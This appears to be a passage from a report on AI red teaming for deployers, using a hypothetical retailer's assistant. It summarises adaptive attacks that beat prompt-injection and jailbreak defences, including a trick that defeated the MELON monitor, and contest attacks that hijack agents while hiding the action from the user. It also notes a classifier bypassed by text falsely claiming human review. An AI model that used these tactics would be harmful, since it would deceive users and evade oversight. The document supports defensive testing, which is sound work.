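Independent testing can mean four things. Testers are independent of the builders if they didn't design or write the system they attack. They are independent of the budget holder if nobody who wants the product launched on time can cut their pay over a bad report. They are independent of the builders' assumptions if they have their own ideas about who might attack and how. They are free to publish if they can tell outsiders what they found, including results the company would rather keep quiet.

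Testers can have one kind of independence and lack the others. Microsoft's red team for Phi-3 was separate from the team that trained the models, but the same company paid both. A security firm that the retailer hires has no stake in the code, but its next contract may depend on the manager whose product it criticises. The table shows which kinds of independence five types of tester usually have, though contracts vary. One of the five, the bug bounty, is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying weakness.

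| Tester | Independent of the builders | Independent of the budget holder | Independent of the builders' assumptions | Free to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | If it has its own manager | No | Weakly, because it shares colleagues and documents with the builders | Only with the company's approval |
| Paid outside firm | Yes | Partly, because it wants repeat business | Partly, because the company briefs it | As far as the contract allows |
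| Bug bounty | Yes | Partly, because the company decides what earns a prize | Strongly, within the rules | Often only once the company agrees to the timing |
| Public competition | Yes | Partly, because AI companies may sponsor the prizes | Strongly, within the organisers' scenarios | The organisers may publish totals but few of the attacks |
| Government institute | Yes | Mostly, but it needs the company's cooperation to get deep access | Strongly, though less so after long collaboration | Partly, depending on its agreement with the company |

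Even contests that look open depend on the companies they test. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading laboratories, launched a public contest in indirect prompt injection with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Gray Swan also runs private contests, whose vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI selects the members of its own network of outside testers, commissions the work and decides who does it, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

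Testers chosen by the company they test can still be critical, even though the company could stop choosing them. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that FAR.AI still openly criticized the safeguards for relying heavily on monitoring that could become a single point of failure. A company that asked only for a count of successful attacks would have missed this criticism.

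### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

People arguing for outside testing most naturally cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025. In it, 14 researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their builders' own tests, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

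All the attacks followed the same loop: propose an attack, score it, then keep and revise the best attempts. In one version, an attacker model read the methods section of the paper describing the defence, then learned through reinforcement learning. In another, a language model rewrote promising attacks from a growing pool.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
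| Prompts that mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% success, against as little as 1% for static attacks |
| A prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
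| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, 95% success for MELON |

Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when they were tailored to its design. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, MELON flags the retrieved text as containing an injection. An attacker who didn't know this succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Knowing the design raised the rate to 95 per cent, because the attacker could tell the model not to follow the injected instructions when it was only summarising.

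These percentages also depend on the underlying model. The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75 per cent of scenarios with no defence, and in 47 to 81 per cent with one of the defences added. The filters also reduced how much ordinary work the models completed. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 74.

More than 500 people then attacked some of the same defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. They didn't know whether a defence was in place.

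The researchers left out one group of defences, in which the agent commits to its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks, but they give the retailer another reason to prefer restrictions in code.

### What the study says about independence

The attackers differed from the builders in several ways besides being outsiders. They included some of the most experienced people in the field, set no tight limit on computing power, and tailored their attacks to each defence. Any of these differences could explain the higher success rates, so the results don't show that builders can't test their own work.

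The paper's researchers also ran the standard prewritten attack from AgentDojo. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, it never worked, while their own search succeeded 89 per cent of the time. The same people ran both attacks, so a change of method was enough to produce the gap.

Some of the attackers had ties to the defences they tested. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote the paper that introduced StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. Both defences failed under attack. The study advises academics to spend time trying to break their own defences, because the people who propose a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

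Independence could still matter indirectly. A researcher who needs a low attack success rate to publish has little reason to spend a month trying to raise it, so a lack of independence may be why so many builders chose weak tests. We can't tell from the study whether builders with the same skill, budget and determination would have done as well.

A crossed experiment could. Several teams would each build a defence, then attack every defence, including their own. All the teams would get the same hours, queries, computing power and documents. The definition of success would have to be the same throughout, as Chouldechova and colleagues require for any comparison of success rates, and the judge shouldn't know which team wrote an attack. A simple model of the result is

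success rate = attacking team's skill + defence's weakness + β

where β applies only when a team attacks its own defence. With two teams, the results might look like this:

| | Attacks on A's defence | Attacks on B's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50% | 80% |
| Team B | 40% | 30% |

The average success rate is 40 per cent for teams attacking their own defence and 60 per cent for teams attacking the other's, so β is −20 points. Differences in skill and weakness cancel out because each team and each defence appears once in each average. Looking only at A's defence would wrongly suggest that builders make better testers, because Team A broke it more often than Team B did, but this happened because Team A is more skilled.

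A real experiment would need many more teams, since two aren't enough to distinguish β from chance. It should also give the documents to some outsiders and not others, because β alone would combine the benefit of a builder's knowledge of the design with the ways the builder's assumptions and pride hinder testing.

### A public competition on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger contest that Gray Swan ran with AI companies, CAISI and AISI. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, for $40,000 in prizes. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user.

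Participants hijacked every model, succeeding 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers hijacked Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Newer models have since replaced both, but a 17-fold difference between leading models of the same period matters to a company choosing one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the same point, and notes that success rates didn't consistently rise or fall with the models' capability.

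The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so people couldn't concentrate on a famous target. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. This makes the comparison more trustworthy than separate tests by each vendor. The rates are less useful to the retailer, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed, and a real attacker would rarely have either advantage.

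Afterwards, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They still did well against other weak models.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation may be enough: an attack that beats a robust model will usually beat a weaker one, but poor attacks that fail on other models can also beat a weak one. Either way, the retailer should ask a testing firm which models its attacks were developed on. Attacks developed on weak models could all fail against a strong one and give the retailer false confidence.

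An outside firm's tools can have blind spots too. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, learned by attacking Claude models. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives Shade's results on another model, cautions readers about comparisons between models.

A large crowd of testers may also be less independent than its size suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In each of four families, one person had written all the attacks. The largest family, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that one participant, the contest might have made several models look safer.

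The contest gave its participants independence from the builders' assumptions, but the companies kept some influence. They helped design the scenarios and sponsor the contest, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while CAISI and AISI received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Thieves could use the other attacks, which is a good reason to withhold them, but most outsiders therefore can't check the results.

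### Government testers and deeper access

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of what government testers had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and visit websites where the user is logged in. CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities, and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

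CAISI's team had expertise in both conventional security and AI agents, so the finding owes as much to skill and scope as to independence.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to close gaps that let harmful content through unscreened. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

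Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its constitutional classifiers. Much as in the gift-card story, text that falsely claimed a human had reviewed it could completely bypass an early classifier, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

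Both companies gave these testers far more access than an attacker would have:

- unfinished versions of the safeguards, so that repairs could come before release
- models with some or all of their protections removed
- internal documents on what the safeguards should block
- live information from the screening systems, such as classifier scores at Anthropic and the monitor's reasoning at OpenAI

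Removing protections helps because one layer can hide the weakness of another. If the retailer's filter stops 99 of every 100 attacks, a tester who can't turn it off will learn little about the refund function behind it, and nobody will know how that function responds when a thief gets past the filter.

Anthropic says the extra access let testers focus on the most valuable areas instead of searching blindly, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says it helped. Neither company compared testers who had this access with testers who didn't, so it is unclear how many findings depended on it. The accounts also give no attack success rates from before and after the repairs. Everyone who wrote about the collaboration took part in it, including AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), whose *Our 2025 year in review* reports dozens of vulnerabilities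 found with the two companies.

Access on this scale also makes testers dependent on the company. Both arrangements were voluntary, and unless a rule requires an outside audit, a company that dislikes the results can decline the next test. Testers who read the builders' documents may also adopt the builders' assumptions. A company with enough money could give the documents to one group of testers from the beginning and have another group start without them.

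### The case for an internal team

An internal red team already has most of the access that AISI had to negotiate. It can read the code and tool logs, and test a feature months before customers see it. It also knows the business, so a member of the retailer's team might remember that the assistant and the call centre change email addresses through the same function, which an outside firm could take a week to discover.

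In-house testing is also faster. The tester can show an attack to the engineer responsible and try the repair the same afternoon, while an outside firm first needs a contract, accounts and a briefing. OpenAI's one-day repair suggests that companies can act on outside findings just as quickly, but that flaw was serious and was reported through an existing channel.

Internal teams can also find things that outsiders miss. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies against Atlas that hadn't appeared in any outside report. But an internal team tends to look where the company already expects trouble, and its manager may have to choose between delaying a launch and playing down a finding. For most companies, it makes sense to have the internal team do the frequent testing and to bring in outsiders before large changes, with the outsiders reporting to someone who isn't responsible for the launch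 date.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers, such as those at universities, may find weaknesses in a public assistant that neither the company nor its contractors thought to look for. But trying jailbreaks usually breaks the provider's terms of service, so these researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two promises that AI companies could make. Under a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it also agrees not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project even without legal action.

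Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. They say uncertainty about suspensions led colleagues to delay work, share findings only with friends, or study less serious problems than they wanted to. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, and they acknowledge that the sample is skewed. It leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether, so it could understate the problem.

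Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to steal customers' data would break the disclosure rules and lose the protection. Preventing wrongful suspensions is harder, because software has to assess the account while the attack is happening. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofit organisations could approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse, or that companies could offer an independent appeal.

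They also insist that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so researchers depended on the goodwill of companies their findings might embarrass.

Legal protection for AI research has improved since 2024, but only in some areas. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities after reading a draft of the proposal. The US Copyright Office refused to recommend an exemption for AI research from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted work. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the office also said jailbreak prompts alone don't violate that section. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties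 for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if somebody else does.

Legislators have done less. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an article on the security research blog *Disclose.io*, reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI. The bills neither made researchers liable nor protected them. The article argues that developers with a new duty to prevent cyberattacks may refuse more requests from legitimate security testers, who increasingly use models in their work. It presents this as an inference, not a requirement of the bills.

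The retailer could publish its own safe harbour, with test accounts and a list of what researchers may try. But it rents its model, and it can't promise that the provider won't act against researchers. GitHub warns researchers that its own safe harbour can't bind any third party. The retailer should therefore get the provider's agreement before inviting outsiders to attack the assistant. Otherwise, a researcher could follow all the retailer's rules and still breach the provider's.

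### Estimating what two teams missed

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many weaknesses both have missed, which neither could do alone. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have used the method in code inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

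Suppose an internal team finds 20 weaknesses in the retailer's assistant, an outside firm finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The firm found five of the internal team's 20, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the weaknesses, its 15 findings are a quarter of 60. In general, if the teams find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses and share m, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

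Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5, or 30 different weaknesses, so about 30 remain unfound.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap, which varies by chance. If there were 60 weaknesses, the overlap would fall between three and seven about nine times in ten, giving estimates from 100 down to 43.

The method also assumes that the assistant stays the same while both teams test it. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which the company doesn't fix the flaws the first team found, to see whether the second team finds them too. The retailer shouldn't leave a flaw that allows gift-card theft on its website, but it can fix the live assistant and have both teams test an unfixed copy.

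Someone has to decide which of the two teams' findings are the same. If one team tells the application that another agent approved a refund, and the other team says that a supervisor did, the retailer could count one weakness or two. Counting two reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. It is probably best to count by the fault an engineer would repair, which makes this one weakness, since both stories exploit the missing check on approvals. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this matching problem as one reason the method fails for fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to find ones that crash it.

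The other reason it gives is that the samples aren't statistically independent, and this is where shared habits distort the estimate most. The method assumes that each team is no more likely to find the weaknesses the other team found than the ones the other team missed. Suppose the assistant really has 120 weaknesses. Both teams use the same public tools and start every conversation with a new account, so neither can find 60 of them. Among the other 60, the internal team finds a third and the firm finds a quarter, each independently of the other. They find 20 and 15, with five in common, as before. The estimate is still 60 in total and 30 unfound, but 90 are actually unfound.

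More generally, let a be the internal team's chance of finding a particular weakness and b the firm's. With reasonably large numbers, the estimate comes out at about

true total × (average of a × average of b) / (average of a × b)

If both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, the average of a × b exceeds the product of the averages, and the estimate is too low. In the example, the averages are 1/6 and 1/8, whose product is 1/48, while the average of a × b is 1/24, so the estimate is half the true number. If the retailer instead divides the work, with one team testing the chat window and the other testing uploaded photos, the teams will share few findings and the estimate will be too high.

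In practice the estimates tend to be too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found this for software inspections, and the shortfall was largest with fewer than four inspectors. Two red teams may well share more habits than two inspectors, because they read the same published jailbreaks and use the same free tools. They may even employ some of the same people, as Kahn reports that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models. The retailer should treat 30 unfound weaknesses as closer to a minimum than a best guess, unless it divided the work between the teams.

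Because teams have different habits, a second team is also more valuable than a second round with the first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats automated tests, human red teams and real incidents as separate ways of finding weaknesses, each with its own blind spots. A team won't find a weakness in its own blind spot no matter how many rounds it runs, but a different team might find it in one.

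## Red-teaming programmes in companies

Companies that train models, such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published most of the evidence on red teaming. They employ specialists to attack their models and can retrain a model that fails a test. A company that only deploys a model, such as a retailer, can usually do neither, so it may gain less from red teaming.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

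Some of the best field evidence on companies that deploy LLMs comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a programme that paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist firms that tested their applications. These included an airport chatbot, a hospital's report summariser and a bank's email generator. Each application had to be live or intended for launch, and the testers had to be external.

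AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 tests, seven of which included red teaming. Most deployers worried more about inaccurate answers than about attackers, which makes sense because 12 of the applications served staff and only five served the public. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined work over two to four weeks. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases because deciding what to test took much of the time.

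The pilot shows that a deployer can arrange an outside test within a few weeks. The organisers didn't ask to see the results, so it doesn't show how many weaknesses the testers found or how many the deployers fixed.

One published case study covers Fourtitude, which sells a customer-service chatbot to utilities and public bodies in Malaysia and feared that the chatbot might offend religious or racial sensitivities. Fourtitude wrote 68 prompts on such topics, and the testing firm AIDX applied ten attack methods to them to produce 680 adversarial cases. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) lists 11 days of work, including one to run the main test. AIDX also ran the same cases on the underlying model, a useful baseline for seeing what the application's own safeguards add. However, the published chart disguises the results.

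Changi Airport's test came closest to a full cycle of attack and repair, with a plan to test the chatbot, improve it and test it again. The testing firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts covering six kinds of harmful content. PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the work, and the chatbot's developer needed roughly a week to connect the chatbot to PRISM Eval's system. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) gives no attack success rates from before or after the improvements, and Salesforce's account of its repeated exercises also lacks them. The AI Verify report notes that the industry has no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport judged the results by its own expectations.

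At a manufacturer, the testers' automated traffic set off the company's defence against denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a system with requests. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) suggests slowing the traffic or exempting the testers' addresses. The retailer might first let the alarm go off once to see whether anyone responds.

The programme became permanent in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), and has since tested a public service chatbot for FairPrice Group, a Singapore supermarket company. Andrews's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* gives some evidence that deployers act on what they learn, describing a bank that kept its application in a pilot stage while it applied the lessons from testing.

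AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the original pilot asked for accredited testers and for common standards, so that two testers would reach the same outcome on the same system. Common scoring rules would help buyers compare reports, but a second red team would add nothing if it always found the same weaknesses as the first.

### Why vendors' figures can't show an effect

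If a security vendor advertises that 80 per cent of its customers had a critical weakness in their first test and only 30 per cent in their second, a retailer might conclude that testing and repair had removed most of the problem.

The figures can't support that conclusion, partly because customers choose whether to return. For example, the vendor might have tested 100 companies, of which 80 failed, and then retested only 40: all 20 that had passed and 20 that had failed. The failure rate among those 40 was 50 per cent in the first test, so if it was 30 per cent in the second, the true fall was from 50 to 30 per cent. The vendor would have no second result for the other 60, all of which had failed the first test.

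Even the smaller fall may not be due to red teaming, because the companies could have switched to a better model between the tests. Only a comparison group of similar companies that the vendor hadn't tested could separate the two effects. The vendor also decides what counts as critical, and if it keeps the scale private, nobody else can check that it applied the same standard in both tests. The first-test figure is an unreliable guide to companies in general, because those that hire a red team may be unusually worried or careful.

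A vendor with a waiting list could produce much better evidence by randomly choosing half of its new customers to test immediately and giving them three months to make repairs. A separate team would then attack all the new customers' applications without knowing which had already been tested. If the applications tested earlier resisted more attacks than the rest, the programme probably helped.

### The charge of "security theater"

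Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that gestures towards red teaming as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures people. They studied 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2.

All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Public accounts often left out how the company had fixed the problems or whether the fixes had worked. Only half gave examples of the harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost. Crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes for each task and tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce.

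Releasing a product after finding a weakness can be the right decision. The retailer should launch its assistant once it has fixed the refund function. But if it publishes neither the finding nor the retest, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the weakness or simply approved the release. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to block it. The retailer can address this by agreeing before the test who may delay the launch, and for what kind of finding.

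The evidence for this charge has limits, because Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching for public reports, and all six involved model developers or a public event. Some developers now publish much more, such as Anthropic's counts of attempts and vulnerabilities for each generation of its classifiers. The charge fits the public record of Singapore's pilot better, because a participant can truthfully say that outside specialists tested its chatbot, but a customer has no way to learn what the specialists found.

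Feffer and colleagues do not want companies to stop red teaming either. In every case they studied, it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They ask for reports that state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what fixes followed, and what other evaluations the system underwent.

The vagueness of the term also makes surveys hard to interpret. A company that ran a free scanner for an hour and one that hired experts for six months could both answer that they red team. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of experts from leading AI laboratories, academia and civil society, in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed that laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. This result reflects expert opinion about laboratories, so it is little evidence of how many deployers test their applications.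 A useful survey would ask deployers when they last tested, how many days they spent, which parts of the application they attacked and how many findings are still open.

In a 2025 paper, Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on finding faults in models and neglect the organisation and the wider system. They want people from several departments to challenge a project at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

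Red teaming the retailer's assistant at inception and retirement would cover risks that tests of the chat window would miss. At inception, the team would ask whether the assistant needs to issue refunds at all. If it only prepared refunds for staff to approve, a thief would also have to fool a person. At retirement, the team would check whether the old assistant's login still worked and whether backups still held customers' conversations.

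Majumdar and colleagues also say that without a process for ranking, repairing and rechecking findings, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They offer arguments and a framework but no measurements, though the attacks that Microsoft and CAISI built from several weaknesses in one application support their view that testing a model alone isn't enough. They admit that the whole framework is hard to coordinate, and applying it would be expensive for a small company. But a one- or two-hour meeting about whether the company's assistant should handle refunds might prevent more fraud than a week of writing jailbreaks.

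### The OWASP manual

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common security risks, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft opened for comment. The retailer examples are illustrative.

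| Phase | What the testers do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Set objectives, choose the team and agree rules | Name wrongful refunds as the main target and decide who can delay a launch |
| Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Learn about the system's design and defences, for example by inferring the model from its refusals | Find out which model and filters the assistant uses |
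| Surface mapping | Chart the ways in, the data flows and the safeguards | Include delivery notes, uploaded photos and account settings |
| Exploitation | Attack the system | Try an invented approval |
| Persistence and escalation | See whether an attack outlasts one conversation or reaches restricted actions | Change an email address on Monday and ask for a gift card on Thursday |
| Impact assessment | Measure the damage and rate its severity | Count the accounts at risk and the cost of each theft |
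| Evaluation and reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them | Report attack success and false alarms |
| Remediation | Turn successful attacks into regression tests and monitoring rules | Rerun the attack after every change and alert the fraud department |

The manual addresses much of the criticism from Feffer and colleagues. A team that follows it has to state its aims before attacking and turn its findings into a defence. The manual also covers false-positive rates, which gives testers a reason to notice when a filter blocks legitimate customers.

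OWASP can't require companies to follow its red-teaming manual or publish their results. A company could complete all eight phases, leave the worst finding unfixed and still advertise that it had used the OWASP method. The manual sets out a sound procedure, but a red team also needs authority from its company to hold back a release.

The eight phases cover less of what Majumdar and colleagues ask for. Surface mapping extends testing well beyond the model, and remediation provides the requested feedback loop. However, the phases describe an attack on a system that is already built or well advanced. By then the retailer has decided to let its assistant issue refunds, and a red team may find it awkward to reopen that decision. The retailer can solve this by holding the planning phase before it designs the assistant.

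It is also too early to know whether the manual makes applications more resilient. A fair test would compare teams using the manual with similarly skilled teams using their own methods for the same number of days.

### What the rules require

On 3 December 2026, six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

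The agreement does not cover companies that only build on these firms' models. Hiring an auditor also differs from hiring a red team, because an auditor can check that a company followed its procedures without attacking its systems. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security researchers who warned that treating a red-team exercise as an audit makes people less willing to share weaknesses.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. It also sets requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but customer refunds aren't on the list.

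Some older laws bind deployers, though they don't mention jailbreaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart require companies that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, where the risk makes this appropriate. These rules apply to the retailer's assistant because it can open customers' orders, but they leave the retailer to decide which tests are enough. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is stricter. It requires financial firms that regulators select, including banks, to undergo a simulated attack on live systems at least every three years. The test would cover a bank's chatbot only if the chatbot supported a critical function.

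None of these rules specifically requires the retailer to red team its assistant, but the retailer can follow voluntary guidance. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers adversarial attacks, data leaks and other risks, and the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) includes steps for budgeting and contracting an outside team. A corporate customer can also require testing in a contract, which may be the most effective rule for many deployers because the customer can refuse to pay.

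### Spending 60 tester-days

Suppose the retailer can afford 60 tester-days a year, about five to ten times the combined effort of many tests in the Singapore pilot. It sets aside about a quarter of them for reproducing findings, helping engineers with repairs and retesting. It considers three plans:

- **Annual outside test:** one 45-day test, with 15 days for repairs.
- **Quarterly internal tests:** four 11-day tests, each with four days for repairs.
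- **Automation and an outside test:** 15 days on a regression suite that runs at every change, one 30-day outside test, and 15 days for repairs.

The formula for how long a weakness stays open gives a rough comparison. The comparison assumes that every test replays all the old attacks and that these still work if a weakness has returned. For new weaknesses, it assumes that each day of testing has a fixed chance of finding them. The table gives the average time a weakness stays open, excluding the time engineers take to repair it.

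| Weakness | Annual outside test | Quarterly internal tests | Automation and an outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repaired weakness that a change brings back | 6 months | 1.5 months | Caught before release |
| A new weakness with a 10% chance of discovery per day | 6.1 months | 2.9 months | 6.5 months |
| A new weakness with a 1% chance of discovery per day | 27 months | 27 months | 40 months |
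| A new weakness hidden by a belief that all the staff share | Depends on difficulty, as above | Open until someone else finds it | Depends on difficulty, as above |

The annual test leaves the assistant exposed to ordinary mistakes for half a year. Quarterly testing does best on easily found weaknesses. However, an attack that takes three weeks to develop wouldn't fit into an 11-day test, so the 27-month figure could be far too optimistic. The internal team also cannot correct for its own blind spots, such as a shared mistake about where customers can change an email address.

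Automated testing nearly eliminates returning weaknesses if someone has written a good test for each one. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is one tool that turns known abuses into tests that run after a change. Automation leaves fewer days to look for new weaknesses, however. The automated plan beats quarterly testing only if returning weaknesses outnumber easily found new ones by more than about two to one, leaving aside hard-to-find weaknesses and blind spots.

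A retailer that changes its prompts every week may well have that many. It could start with the automated plan and spend fewer days on the suite in the second year, since most of the tests would already exist. If maintenance took five days instead of 15, the retailer could use the other ten for a short internal test midway between the outside ones.

If the annual test used the days reserved for repair and ran for all 60 days, easily found weaknesses would stay open for about three days less on average, and hard ones for 20 months instead of 27. But any delay in repairs adds to the times in every row of the table. If engineers took three months to act on each quarterly report, the average for easily found weaknesses would rise from 2.9 months to 5.9, almost as long as with an annual test and prompt repairs. The retailer therefore has to book the engineers as well as the testers before either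 group knows what the test will find.

### What a buyer should ask to see

A vendor may offer a retailer a finished assistant and say that it "was red teamed". Many buyers can't tell whether a testing firm examined how a system behaves in real use or only ran a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*. OWASP has published criteria for spotting these "jailbreak-only" services.

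A red team also needs tools that suit the threat it is testing. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares an AI red team to people hired to test a bank's security. Lockpicks help them test the doors but would look suspicious if they were trying to talk their way past the staff. A team equipped for the wrong threat can leave the bank with a false sense of security.

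The question bank that Feffer and colleagues compiled covers an exercise from planning to repair. Combined with the evidence on scope, frequency and independence, it suggests these requests:

| Ask to see | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| The date of the test, the exact version and every change since | The vendor has replaced the model and not retested |
| The parts attacked, the outcomes sought and the routes left out | The testers attacked only the model, or never touched the refund tool |
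| Who tested, who paid them and what access they had | The people who built the safeguards are the only ones who attacked them |
| The days spent, the number of attempts and whether testers adapted their attacks | The report gives only a percentage |
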